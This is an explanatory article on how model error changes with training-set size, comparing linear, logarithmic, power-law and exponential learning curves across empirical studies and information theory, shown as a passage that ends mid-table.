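# How model performance grows with the number of training examples: linear growth, power laws and saturating exponentials

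## What shapes can a learning curve have, and what does each say about the next example?

In machine learning, a learning curve is a graph of how well a model performs on new cases, plotted against the number of examples in its training data. The idea comes from the psychology of memory. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) credits the first such curves to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who reported in 1885 how many repetitions a person needed to memorise ever longer strings of meaningless syllables. Today learning curves are mainly used for planning. Labelled data cost money, so someone with 1,000 examples wants to know how much another 1,000 would improve the model. That depends on the shape of the curve. If it is a straight line, the next 1,000 examples help as much as the last 1,000 did, but if it approaches a limit exponentially, they may add almost nothing. A power law lies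 between the two, with each example helping less than the one before but the gains continuing over a very large number of examples.

### Error, loss and the floor

A spam filter, for example, is trained on n emails that people have marked as spam or not spam. Its test error is the share of emails outside the training data that it misclassifies. Its accuracy is the share it classifies correctly, or 1 minus the test error. The test error depends partly on luck, because one batch of 100 training emails may be more instructive than another. Viering and Loog therefore define the learning curve as the average test error of many filters, each trained on its own set of n emails drawn from the same source.

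Most modern filters output a probability as well as a label, and the usual score for a probability is cross-entropy loss. This is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, averaged over the test cases. The unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit for base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The loss on an email is 0.105 nats if the filter gave the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 nats if it gave it 0.01. The lowest average loss any predictor can achieve is the entropy, which is the average loss of a predictor that knows the true probabilities.

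If nine in ten messages of a certain kind are spam and nothing in the text distinguishes the tenth, the best possible filter gives each message a 90% probability of being spam. It labels them all spam, is wrong about 10% of them, and has an average loss of 0.325 nats. More training data can't lower either number. This is the floor of the learning curve, and the error above it, which more data can remove, is the excess error. Cross-entropy loss is exactly the sum of the two. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) interprets the floor as the entropy of the data and the excess as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. This assumes the model could match the true probabilities if it had unlimited data and size. A filter that can only count words has a higher floor, because that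 limitation causes some mistakes that more emails can't fix.

Nobody knows the exact floor for human text. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimates it at about 0.593 bits per byte by extrapolating from published models. The best of those models reached 0.638, which would be only about 0.045 bits per byte above the floor.

### Examples are not training steps

Many practitioners also use "learning curve" for a plot of loss against training steps, the small adjustments made to a model during training. Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, explain why this plot means something different from a plot against the number of examples, even when the two look alike. A curve over steps shows how much the learner can extract from a fixed data set by going over the same examples repeatedly, while a curve over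 examples shows how performance changes as the learner gets more information.

The same model's learning curve can have one shape when plotted against training steps and another when plotted against training examples. If the loss surface is shaped like a well-curved bowl, gradient descent, the standard training method, closes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining gap to the minimum loss at every step, so the gap shrinks at least exponentially in the number of steps. The same model's test error may still fall as a power law in the number of examples. Novikov (2026) concludes in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* that calling a curve "exponential" or "power-law" is meaningful only when the axis is named.

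Developers often train language models in a single pass, so every step uses new tokens (words or pieces of words) and the axis could show either steps or data. But the loss halfway through a long run is not the loss of a run that ended there, because developers usually lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, near the end of a run, and it is still high at the halfway point. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, show that a formula fitted to the final losses of complete runs gives biased predictions for the points in between. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) reports that, with the common cosine schedule, the best result at any token count came from the run whose schedule ended at that count. The bias can also go the other way. In *Selecting Repetition Counts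 Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), which trained on repeated data, two runs had processed the same number of tokens and differed only in their schedules, and the one with the longer schedule had a loss 0.034 nat lower. A reliable curve over tokens therefore needs a complete run for every point.

### Four formulas

Viering and Loog list fourteen formulas that researchers have fitted to learning curves. Most arguments about the value of data rely on four simple ones, which differ in their marginal return, the expected improvement from one more example. In the table, n counts examples (or tokens, for a language model), ln is the natural logarithm, and the other letters are constants that vary from task to task.

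| Shape | Formula | Gain from the next example | Straight line when one plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear growth | score = a + k·n | k | score against n |
| Log-linear growth | score = a + b·ln n | about b/n | score against log n |
| Power law with a floor | error = floor + A·n^(−α) | about α × excess / n | log of excess against log n |
| Saturating exponential with a floor | error = floor + B·exp(−c·n) | about c × excess | log of excess against n |

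Each example removes a constant share, c, of the remaining excess on the exponential, but a shrinking share, α/n, on the power law. The ten-thousandth example on a power law therefore removes a tenth of the share that the thousandth did. Improvement on a power law slows both because less excess remains and because each example removes a smaller share of it.

Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, calculate that halving the excess error on a power law takes 2^(1/α) times the data. That is twice as much data when the exponent α is 1, about ten times as much when it is 0.3, and about a thousand times as much when it is 0.1. On an exponential, each halving takes the same number of additional examples, 0.69/c, however low the error already is.

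The marginal return is an average, and a single example can help far more or less than the formula predicts, or do harm. In *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024) measured the contributions of individual examples directly. Using 1,000 film reviews, they trained simple classifiers on random subsets of 100 to 1,000 reviews, with and without each review in turn, and averaged 1,000 such comparisons at every size. For most reviews, the average contribution shrank as a power of the subset size. Across their experiments, the exponents often lay between 1 and 1.5. An error proportional to n^(−α) has a marginal return proportional to n^(−α−1), so these exponents roughly match learning curves with α between 0 and 0.5. Individual trials were much noisier than the averages, and the same review often helped in one subset and hurt in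 another.

### How the shapes look on different axes

Only linear growth is a straight line on ordinary axes. The other three all improve quickly and then flatten, which makes them hard to tell apart by eye.

On a logarithmic scale for n, every doubling has the same width. Log-linear growth is a straight line on this scale, and linear growth curves upward more and more steeply. A saturating exponential is flat at first, then drops and flattens again, with the excess error falling from 90% to 10% of its initial value within about a twentyfold range of n. If n is on an ordinary scale and the excess error is on a logarithmic one, the exponential is a straight line with slope −c, and the power law starts steep and levels off. If both scales are logarithmic, the power law is a straight line with slope −α, and the exponential falls below it more and more steeply. Covert and colleagues call a straight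 line on two logarithmic scales "log-linear", but elsewhere, including in the table above, the term means a straight line when the score, on an ordinary scale, is plotted against the logarithm of n.

The power law is straight on log-log axes only after one has subtracted the floor. Someone who plots the total error gets a curve whose slope at each point is

−α × excess / (excess + floor).

While the excess is much larger than the floor, the slope is close to −α. As the excess shrinks, the floor makes up more of the total error and the line bends towards the horizontal, even though the excess is still falling with the same exponent. For example, if α is 0.3 and the floor is 0.05, an excess of 0.20 at 1,000 examples gives an apparent exponent of 0.24, which falls to 0.16 by 64,000 examples. Once the floor makes up half of the total error, the apparent exponent is half the real one. Barkeshli,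 Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that leaving the floor out can understate exponents by more than a factor of two in practice. This omission is fairly common. *Scaling Learned Image Compression Models up to 1 Billion* (2025), which deals with growing models and computation, describes the split into entropy and divergence but then fits a power law with no floor.

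The curve is also nearly flat at the start, because a model with very few examples does little better than guess. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) sketches the whole curve as this plateau, then a power-law stretch, then a second flattening at the error floor. An exponent describes only the power-law stretch. The second flattening appeared only in the paper's toy problems, and its real applications had not reached it.

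### The same start, three different futures

Suppose three spam filters each have an excess error of 0.20 after 1,000 emails. The first filter's excess error follows a power law with α = 0.3, the second's is proportional to 1/n, and the third's halves with every additional 1,000 emails.

| Training emails | Power law, α = 0.3 | 1/n curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
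| 2,000 | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 4,000 | 0.132 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| 8,000 | 0.107 | 0.025 | 0.0016 |
| 64,000 | 0.057 | 0.0031 | 2 × 10^(−20) |

After one doubling, the second and third filters have the same rate of avoidable mistakes, so nobody could tell from those two points which was which. By 8,000 emails, their rates differ by a factor of sixteen. The last entry in the exponential column is absurd as a forecast because it amounts to one avoidable mistake in 50 billion billion emails, and any rare kind of message that the formula leaves out would cause far more mistakes than that.

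Which curve gains the most from one more email depends on how many emails the model has already trained on. At 1,000 emails, one more prevents about 60 mistakes per million on the power law, 200 on the 1/n curve and 139 on the exponential. At 8,000, the figures are 4.0, 3.1 and 1.1. The power law, the slowest of the three, now gains the most because it has the most left to learn, so a relatively large gain at this stage doesn't show that a curve is fast.

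### Three meanings of "linear"

People use "linear" for three of these behaviours. In ordinary speech, linear growth means that the score rises in proportion to n, for example by one point for every 100 additional emails.

Learning theorists say that error falls at a "linear rate" when it is proportional to 1/n, which is the power law with α = 1. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) uses the term this way throughout. On ordinary axes, this error follows a flattening curve rather than a straight line. In the table, it falls by 0.10 between 1,000 and 2,000 emails, and it would fall by only 0.033 over the next thousand.

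A third usage appears in charts of test scores, where the points lie on a straight line but the horizontal axis is logarithmic. The score rises with log n, so each doubling of the data raises it by the same amount. Sometimes the straight line is due more to the scoring rule than to the learner. The three usages differ in how much the next example adds. Doubling the data leaves the value of the next example unchanged under linear growth, halves it under log-linear growth and quarters it on a 1/n curve.

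"Exponential" is also used in two nearly opposite senses. People who say that progress needs exponentially more data are describing log-linear growth or something slower. In a saturating exponential, the error itself shrinks exponentially, so a few more examples reduce it substantially.

### Why a bounded score cannot grow linearly for ever

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and label noise usually limits it to less. Any upward-sloping line eventually crosses that limit, and its error then grows with every example. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), for instance, a text classifier answered 69.4% of test items correctly before any task-specific training, 74.3% after 143 labelled examples and 86.9% after 2,818. At the pace of the first 143 examples, accuracy would have reached 97%, roughly the highest the labels allow, after about 800 examples, and 166% after 2,818.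 Each example after the first 143 added, on average, a seventh as much accuracy as each of those had.

Logarithmic growth also passes any ceiling eventually, but later than linear growth does. A straight line in log n through the last two of those measurements gains 2.9 points per doubling and reaches 97% near 31,000 examples. Viering and Loog distrust logarithmic fits because a formula without a bound must eventually fit a bounded performance measure arbitrarily badly. Cross-entropy cannot drop below the entropy of the data, so it cannot fall in a straight line forever either. The argument does not apply to quantities without a ceiling, such as a count of stored facts, as long as there are new facts to store.

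A straight line can still describe a short enough stretch of the curve very well. The gain on a saturating exponential, B·(1 − exp(−c·n)), is almost exactly B·c·n while c·n is small. For a filter whose excess error halves every 1,000 emails, the straight line overstates the gain by about 5% at 144 emails and by 58% at 1,443.

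## Which shapes have been measured in practice?

Most measured learning curves flatten as n grows, and a power law with a floor usually describes them fairly well. Studies that compared it with other formulas disagree about how often it fits best, partly because many used small data sets and partly because only some of the formulas had a floor. For large neural networks, researchers have fitted power laws over much wider ranges of n but have rarely tried other formulas.

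### Early forecasts with power laws

In the early 1990s, a group at AT&T Bell Laboratories had to decide whether a new neural network for reading handwritten digits was worth three weeks of training on 60,000 images. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Curves* (1993), describe how they forecast the result from smaller training sets. They assumed that the test error falls towards its floor as a power law, while the error on the training images themselves rises towards the same floor at the same rate:

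test error = floor + b·n^(−α)

training error = floor − b·n^(−α)

The training error rises with the number of images because a network can fit a few almost perfectly, but not many. The difference between the test and training errors is 2b·n^(−α), which is a straight line on log-log axes. Their sum is twice the floor, so the group could estimate the floor long before the test error had flattened.

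Cortes and colleagues measured the new network's error at three training set sizes and predicted that, with all 60,000 images, its test error would be less than half that of the older network, LeNet. After the full training, the measured error agreed well with the forecast. Across their experiments the exponents lay between 0.5 and 1, as calculations from statistical physics had suggested. Tasks with a higher error floor also had smaller exponents, so the hard tasks were both slower to learn and worse in the end. The theory did not explain this pattern. Cortes and colleagues fitted only a power law, so their results show that it was good enough for this purpose, but not whether another formula would have done as well.

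In *Modeling decision tree performance with the power law*, Frey and Fisher (1999) trained C4.5, a standard algorithm for building decision trees, on 14 small public data sets. Decision trees classify a case by putting it through a series of simple tests. According to Viering and Loog, the power law fitted better than a straight line, a logarithm or an exponential on 12 of the 14 data sets. Neither the power law nor the exponential had a floor, which put the exponential at a greater disadvantage. Without a floor, an exponential has to keep removing the same share of the total error with every hundred examples until almost nothing is left, and few real classifiers improve like that. Later studies gave the power law a floor and still favoured it, including one with larger data sets and one covering 30 machine-translation settings.

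### One research group, two answers

Boštjan Brumen, a computer scientist at the University of Maribor, has published evidence for both the exponential and the power law. In 2014, he and four co-authors trained the decision-tree algorithm C4.5 on 121 data sets and found that at least one simple formula fitted well on 86 of them. According to Viering and Loog, the exponential with a floor had the lowest error on 64 data sets and the power law with a floor on 13. This comparison used only the points the formulas were fitted to, so it didn't test whether the exponential could predict performance at other training-set sizes.

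Seven years later, Brumen, Černezel and Bošnjak (2021), in *Overview of Machine Learning Process Modelling*, repeated the comparison on 130 data sets and found that the power law fit best. They had added three kinds of learner: neural networks, support vector machines (which separate classes with the widest possible margin) and naive Bayes (which treats each feature as independent evidence). They also added 25 examples at each point on the curve instead of 10, because the smaller steps had produced too many ragged curves, and kept the class proportions of the full data in every training subset. Any of these changes could have affected which shape fit best.

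The 2021 study fitted a power law, an exponential and a logarithm to the first quarter, half and three quarters of each curve, and to the whole curve. On the complete curves, the power law beat the exponential and both beat the logarithm. On the first quarter, the power law and the exponential fitted about equally well (p = 0.13). Their forecasts from that quarter also did not differ significantly in mean squared error (p = 0.10), although a second measure favoured the power law. When fitted to at least half of each curve, the power law did better on every measure.

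The tie is unsurprising, since both formulas have three adjustable constants and the first quarter could contain as few as five points. Each point also came from a single train-test split, so individual curves have a lot of noise.

Brumen and colleagues note that their result differs from one in psychology. Some researchers there have found that individual people improve exponentially with practice, and that the power law appears only after averaging over people. In the machine-learning data, the power law described single learners on single data sets.

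### Why short curves can look exponential

The spam filters from the previous section show why these curves are hard to tell apart. Suppose the true excess error follows a power law with α = 0.3, which makes it 0.200 after 1,000 emails, 0.162 after 2,000 and 0.144 after 3,000. An exponential with a floor can pass exactly through all three points, and it predicts 0.135 after 4,000 emails, where the true value is 0.132. On a test set of 1,000 emails, chance alone moves the measured error rate by about one percentage point, roughly four times the difference between those two values.

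The exponential fits this well by levelling off at 0.126, which implies that most of the remaining excess is permanent. But the true excess falls to 0.107 by 8,000 emails and 0.057 by 64,000. Someone who trusted the exponential would stop collecting data at 4,000 emails and miss more than half of the improvement still available.

On easy data sets, a learner may get close to its error floor within a few dozen examples. Nearly every measurement after that lies on the flat part of the curve, so any formula with a floor will fit, and the curve gives almost no information about how the error fell.

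Some curves, however, are probably exponential. Viering and Loog describe an experiment with neural networks on four artificial problems that the networks could in principle solve perfectly. The learning curves were exponential on the two problems with binary inputs and followed a power law on the two with real-valued inputs, although the difference in fit was not always clear. It made no difference whether a straight boundary could separate the classes. In another study, of several learners on four data sets, a logarithm fit best, but the study did not test a power law with a floor, and its author suspected that the early part of the curves had dominated the fit.

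### Sixteen formulas compared

The widest comparison of formulas is in *LCDB 1.0* (Mohr, Viering and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the Learning Curves Database. The database contains curves for 20 standard classifiers on nominally 246 data sets. The training sets start at 16 examples and grow by a factor of about 1.4 at each step, and each point is an average over 25 splits of the data.

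Mohr and colleagues fitted 16 formulas to the early part of each curve and used them to predict the error at the largest training size. The table gives the average rank of ten of these formulas. A rank of 1 would mean the formula was always the best of the 16. The middle columns show forecasts from the first 5% and the first 80% of the data, and the last column shows how closely each formula fitted the points it was given.

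| Formula | All forecasts | From 5% of data | From 80% of data | Fit to known points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted power law, 4 constants | 5.95 | 6.48 | 5.65 | 3.28 |
| Morgan–Mercer–Flodin (MMF), 4 constants | 6.08 | 6.91 | 5.59 | 2.64 |
| No change from the last point | 6.34 | 7.27 | 5.16 | 15.58 |
| Stretched exponential (Weibull), 4 constants | 6.58 | 7.28 | 6.12 | 3.76 |
| Power law with a floor | 7.26 | 7.41 | 7.34 | 7.67 |
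| Exponential with a floor | 8.75 | 8.23 | 9.48 | 8.60 |
| Logarithm | 9.58 | 8.72 | 10.24 | 11.51 |
| Power law without a floor | 10.32 | 9.28 | 11.02 | 11.89 |
| Straight line | 14.10 | 13.93 | 13.62 | 12.85 |
| Exponential without a floor | 14.89 | 14.68 | 14.40 | 13.65 |

The three formulas with four constants did well, but they don't belong to one family. The shifted power law replaces n with n + d, which lets the curve start more gently. The MMF formula looks unfamiliar but is close to a power law too. It can be written as

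error = c + (a − c) · b / (b + n^d)

so it begins near a, stays there while n^d is small compared with b, and then turns into a power law with floor c and exponent d. The stretched exponential replaces exp(−c·n) with exp(−c·n^d). When d is below 1, it falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential over a long range, but it eventually falls faster than any power law. Pairwise significance tests put MMF first and the stretched exponential second, even though the shifted power law had the best average rank. A fourth constant therefore improved the forecasts more reliably than the choice between a power law and an exponential did.

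Among formulas with three constants, the power law beat the exponential, and its lead in average rank grew from 0.8 places when the forecasts used 5% of the data to 2.1 places when they used 80%. This matches what Brumen and colleagues saw on longer curves. However, the size of the lead is uncertain. The 16 formulas include two algebraically equivalent versions of the exponential with a floor, but the first had an average forecast rank of 8.75 and the second 8.18. Only the fitting procedure can explain this difference, and Mohr and colleagues warn that they had various problems with fitting.

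When 80% of the data was in use, the simplest forecast in the table, that the error would not change, was the best. Many of these curves had nearly stopped falling by then, and a formula that predicted further improvement was more likely to be wrong than right.

### When more data makes a learner worse

The usual formulas all assume that more examples never hurt and that each one helps less than the one before. Mohr and colleagues concluded from the first version of the database that the large majority of curves mostly behave this way. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) argues that this conclusion was premature. The earlier analysis compared only neighbouring training sizes, so it missed slow deterioration over a longer range, and it did not test which violations were larger than chance would produce.

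The new version covers 32 learners and 265 data sets, 72 of which come from a curated collection that leaves out very easy problems. It includes most learners both with and without feature scaling, a routine step that puts all input columns on a similar numerical range. Each training set is about 9% larger than the last, which gives four times as many points per curve as before, and each point is again an average of 25 runs. The project took about 800,000 hours of processor time.

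Yan and colleagues define violations of monotonicity and convexity. If C(n) is the average error after n examples, a curve violates monotonicity when C is higher at some size than at a smaller one. The size of the violation is the largest such rise between any two points. A curve violates convexity, and so breaks the rule of diminishing returns, when a point lies above the straight line between an earlier and a later point. If the error is 0.30 at 100 examples, 0.29 at 200 and 0.10 at 300, the line passes through 0.20 at 200 examples and the curve is 0.09 above it. The error fell throughout, but it fell by only 0.01 between 100 and 200 examples and by 0.19 between 200 and 300.

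The 25 runs use matching splits at every size, so a paired t-test can check whether the largest violation on a curve is real. Yan and colleagues divide a 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. A curve with 60 sizes, which reaches about 2,650 examples, has 1,770 pairs of points and 34,220 triples, so only very clear violations count as significant.

On the curated data sets without scaling, 9.9% of curves violated monotonicity, 11.5% violated convexity, and 14.9% violated at least one of the two. Across all 265 data sets, 15.4% had at least one violation. The same test found violations in 8.1% of the curves in the older database. A slightly less strict correction raised the rate in the new database to about 19%. Since the test could produce up to 5% false alarms, Yan and colleagues consider the new results well above chance and the old ones barely above it.

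The rate depends heavily on the learner. These figures are for all data sets, without scaling:

| Learner | Curves with a violation |
|---|---|
| CatBoost (an ensemble of trees) | 1.5% |
| Single decision tree | 1.5% |
| Random forest | 3.0% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% |
| Support vector machine, radial kernel | 15.8% |
| Ridge classifier | 17.0% |
| Multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network) | 27.9% |
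| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% |
| Support vector machine, sigmoid kernel | 58.1% |
| TabNet (a neural network for tables) | 74.3% |

Linear discriminant analysis often shows "peaking", in which the error falls, rises to a peak and falls again as examples are added. The peak comes when the number of examples is about equal to the number of input features. The method then has barely enough data to estimate how the features vary together, so small random variations in the sample greatly change the boundary it draws. More examples remove the problem. Peaking appeared on 37.5% of the curated data sets for this learner and on 5.0% of all the curated curves.

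The support vector machine with a sigmoid kernel showed "dipping" on 56.9% of the curated data sets, meaning that its error got worse with more training examples and had not recovered by the end of the curve. Some of these curves might recover with more examples, so this percentage depends on how much data was available.

TabNet seldom gets worse with more data, but its error stays high for a long time and then drops suddenly, so its learning curve is not convex. Yan and colleagues suspect that its default settings suit large data sets but not small ones, and TabNet does perform competitively once training sets are large. Any curve that starts flat and then falls must violate diminishing returns somewhere, so the initial plateau in the curve that *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* sketches is a milder case of the same violation.

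Feature scaling reduced violations for some learners and increased them for others. On the curated data sets, standardising the inputs lowered the perceptron's violation rate from 29.2% to 6.9%. Rescaling each column to a fixed range lowered the ridge classifier's rate from 20.8% to 5.6%, but raised the rate from 5.6% to 18.1% for the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each case to the class with the closest average. The rate for linear discriminant analysis hardly changed. All the learners ran with default settings, and nobody has yet checked how many violations would remain after careful tuning.

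These irregular curves are also harder to fit, and the typical squared error of a four-constant power law was more than ten times as large on non-monotone curves as on monotone ones. Someone planning data collection for a tree ensemble can use the usual formulas fairly safely. With an untuned neural network or a discriminant classifier, a rise in error between two early measurements may be real, and it is little help in predicting the error at ten times the data.

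### Neural networks over wider ranges

Three quarters of the data sets in the newer database have fewer than 10,000 examples. The main evidence for power laws at larger scales began with *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, a 2017 study by Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu. They measured six kinds of network across translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each network, they divided a large data set into subsets, each twice the size of the last, spanning two to three orders of magnitude. For each subset, they searched for the best model size and often the best training settings. The work took about 50 years of GPU time.

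Theory at the time mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, meaning that each doubling of the data would remove 29% or 50% of the excess error. The measured exponents were usually between 0.07 and 0.35, so each doubling removed between 5% and 22%. Better architectures and optimisers reduced the error at every dataset size but did not seem to raise the exponent, which was about the same for the models within each domain.

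In translation, the measured exponent depends heavily on whether model size is held fixed. Hestness and colleagues used a dataset of 4.5 million pairs of German and English sentences. When they kept a network at 17 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), the error followed a power law with a floor and an exponent of 0.36. At 48 million parameters, the exponent was 0.30. When they instead chose the best model size for each amount of data, it was only about 0.13. A fixed network approaches its floor relatively fast because it runs out of capacity, whereas increasing its size with the data allows slower but continued improvement. An exponent for translation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the model size was chosen.

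Viering and Loog criticize this study and several that followed it. Hestness and colleagues did not compare the power law with any other formula or report a general analysis of how well it fitted. The straight line also appeared only after they had tuned the model at every size. Viering and Loog mention another study of deep networks that did include a floor and found exponents of 0.3 and 0.7, larger than most of those Hestness and colleagues found. They conclude that the power law was only a good candidate.

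Even without a formal test, the Baidu curves are evidence against an ordinary saturating exponential. As the previous section showed, nearly all of such a curve's decline happens within about a twentyfold range of n, whereas the Baidu curves decline steadily over a hundredfold or thousandfold range. A stretched exponential or a sum of several exponentials could still produce such a long decline, and the study did not test either.

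### Language models and the missing floor

Two formulas have shaped most later work on language models. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained large models on subsets of a collection of web text, stopping each run when the test loss no longer improved. With n in tokens and the loss in nats per token, they found

loss = (5.4 × 10^13 / n)^0.095

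Each doubling of the data lowers this loss by about 6%. The formula has no floor, so it must eventually fail.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a floor and a term for model size. They fitted more than 400 training runs and obtained

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 · P^(−0.34) + 410.7 · n^(−0.28)

where P is the number of parameters. For a model of fixed size, the first two terms are together the floor, and only the third shrinks as n grows.

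Much of the difference between the exponents of 0.095 and 0.28 could come from the missing floor, which makes an exponent look smaller than it is. For a very large model, the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues has an apparent exponent of about 0.12 at one billion tokens and 0.08 at ten billion, on either side of the earlier estimate of 0.095. The two groups used different text and split it into tokens differently, so the agreement may be partly luck.

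Even with a floor in the formula, the exponent is hard to estimate precisely. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, recovered the data behind a published chart of the 2022 runs and refitted the same formula, a power law with a floor. They obtained a floor of 1.82 and a data exponent of 0.37. At 1.4 trillion tokens, the original constants imply that unlimited further data would lower the loss by 0.16 nats, about twice the 0.075 nats implied by the new ones.

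That makes it hard to judge whether exponents are nearly universal. Different models may have similar exponents because of a property of the data, or because the studies chose model sizes and treated the floor in the same way. In the translation results, exponents differ by nearly a factor of three on a single data set.

Newer studies still rely on the power law. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on how performance changes with scale. Of these, 45 described the trend with a power law, and most left out details needed to reproduce the fit. This agreement is weaker evidence for the power law than 45 comparisons between formulas would be, because a study that fits only one formula cannot show that another fits better.

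The shape can also change with the measure of performance. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, that were trained on different amounts of text. After the same further training to follow instructions, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard tests than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Anyone forecasting from the loss before that further training would have expected the version trained on more text to do better.

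## How much information does each new example carry?

Curve fitting shows that returns usually diminish as data accumulate, but it doesn't explain why. Information theory partly explains this. It measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss, and it can be used to calculate how much one more example reduces a learner's uncertainty about the source of its data. For an ideal learner, this reduction equals the excess error when error is measured as cross-entropy loss (log loss).

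### Half a bit per doubling

Stone (2025), in *Why Bigger Training Sets Must Yield Diminishing Returns*, works through the simplest case, which is estimating an average. Suppose someone estimates the average length of spam emails from a sample of n, and individual lengths have a standard deviation of σ. The sample average typically misses the true one by about σ/√n. For large n, these misses follow a bell curve, whose entropy is

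H(n) = ½ log₂(2πe·σ²/n) = constant − ½ log₂ n bits.

One more email therefore reduces the uncertainty by

H(n) − H(n+1) = ½ log₂((n+1)/n) bits.

The spread σ cancels out, so the gain is the same whether email lengths vary a little or a lot. It is 0.5 bits when n is 1, 0.069 bits when n is 10, 0.0072 bits when n is 100 and 0.00072 bits when n is 1,000. For large n it is about 0.72/n. Each doubling of n adds half a bit, so going from one million emails to two million adds as much information about the average as going from 100 to 200. A sample of a million emails gives only about ten bits more than a single email.

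Stone concludes that no training item can add more information than this to any AI system, whatever the task, number of parameters or training algorithm, and that diminishing returns are therefore inevitable. The University of Sheffield's repository lists Stone's preprint as submitted to *Neural Computation* in 2025, and it does not seem to have been published since.

### Excess loss equals information

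A more general result does not assume bell curves. Let θ stand for everything about the source that the learner does not initially know, such as how often each word occurs in spam. The examples are independent once θ is fixed. A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible value of θ, and revises these probabilities after each example. It predicts the next label by averaging the predictions for each value of θ, weighted by their current probabilities.

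Let D be the n examples seen so far and Y the label of the next one. The learner's average log loss on Y is H(Y | D), the entropy of Y for someone who knows D. Someone who knew θ itself would have an average loss of H(Y | θ), which is the floor. The excess loss is the difference:

excess = H(Y | D) − H(Y | θ) = I(Y; θ | D)

The last term is the mutual information between the label Y and the source θ, given the data so far. Mutual information is symmetric, so knowing θ would reduce uncertainty about Y by the same amount, on average, as seeing Y reduces uncertainty about θ. The excess log loss after n examples therefore equals the average information gain about θ from example n+1.

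It takes one more line to prove that this gain never increases. Let Y′ be the label after Y. Then

H(Y′ | D, Y) ≤ H(Y′ | D) = H(Y | D).

The inequality holds because extra knowledge cannot raise entropy on average. The equality holds because, to someone who has seen only D, the next two examples are interchangeable. The floor is the same for both, so the excess after n+1 examples is at most the excess after n. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) gives this proof and also shows that the total information an ideal learner has acquired about θ equals the sum of its excess losses so far, with both measured in nats. This sum is the area between the learning curve and the floor.

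These statements are about averages. As *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth* (2025) emphasises, information gain is a property of the prior and the possible data together, not of any single run. After twenty heads, seeing a tail may well leave someone less sure about the coin. The prior must also be right, meaning that the true θ is a random draw from it. Outside this setting, the guarantee has to be proved case by case. *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (2025) proves that, for linear regression with Gaussian inputs and noise, the average log loss of the maximum-likelihood model never rises as examples are added.

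### A steady flow of information can mean no progress

The information each example carries equals the excess loss, so it is the height of the learning curve, not its slope. The improvement in loss from one more example is the difference between the information carried by two successive examples, so if every example carried the same amount, the loss would not fall.

This can happen even to an ideal learner. For example, a learner might have to work out which of 100 switches are connected to a lamp that is on whenever an odd number of the connected switches are up. There are 2^100 equally likely wirings, so there are 100 bits to learn. Each example shows a random setting of the switches and whether the lamp is on. The learner can work out the lamp's state for a new setting only if that setting is a combination of earlier ones. Otherwise, both states are equally likely.

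| Examples seen | Information in the next example | Accuracy of an ideal learner |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.999 bits | about 50% |
| 100 | 0.39 bits | about 81% |
| 110 | 0.0005 bits | 99.98% |

After 90 examples the learner has nearly 90 of the 100 bits and still does no better than a coin toss. About twenty more examples then make it nearly perfect. Information per example never rises, consistent with the proof, but improvement per example rises sharply before it falls. Stone's inference from diminishing information to diminishing returns on performance is therefore not valid in general. The theorem guarantees only that the curve never goes up, so it can still stay flat for a long time and then drop, as many of the TabNet curves in the previous section did.

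*Predictability, complexity and learning* (Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, 2001) describes a source with one unknown number that can behave in a similar way. The probability of an observation rises and falls in a wave across the possible values, and the unknown number sets the wave's frequency. The prior allows very high frequencies. With few observations, a much higher, wrong frequency fits the data better than the true one, because nearly all the points can sit on its crests. More data eventually rule out all the wrong frequencies, and the estimate then moves quickly to the right value.

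### How much is there to learn?

The area under the excess-loss curve is the total information learned, so the excess loss at any point is the rate at which that total is growing. Three cases cover most of the theory.

| What there is to learn | Total information after n examples | Excess log loss after n examples |
|---|---|---|
| A finite amount | approaches a limit | eventually falls faster than 1/n |
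| k continuous parameters | about (k/2)·ln n nats | about k/(2n) nats |
| Unbounded complexity | proportional to n^(1−α) | proportional to n^(−α) |

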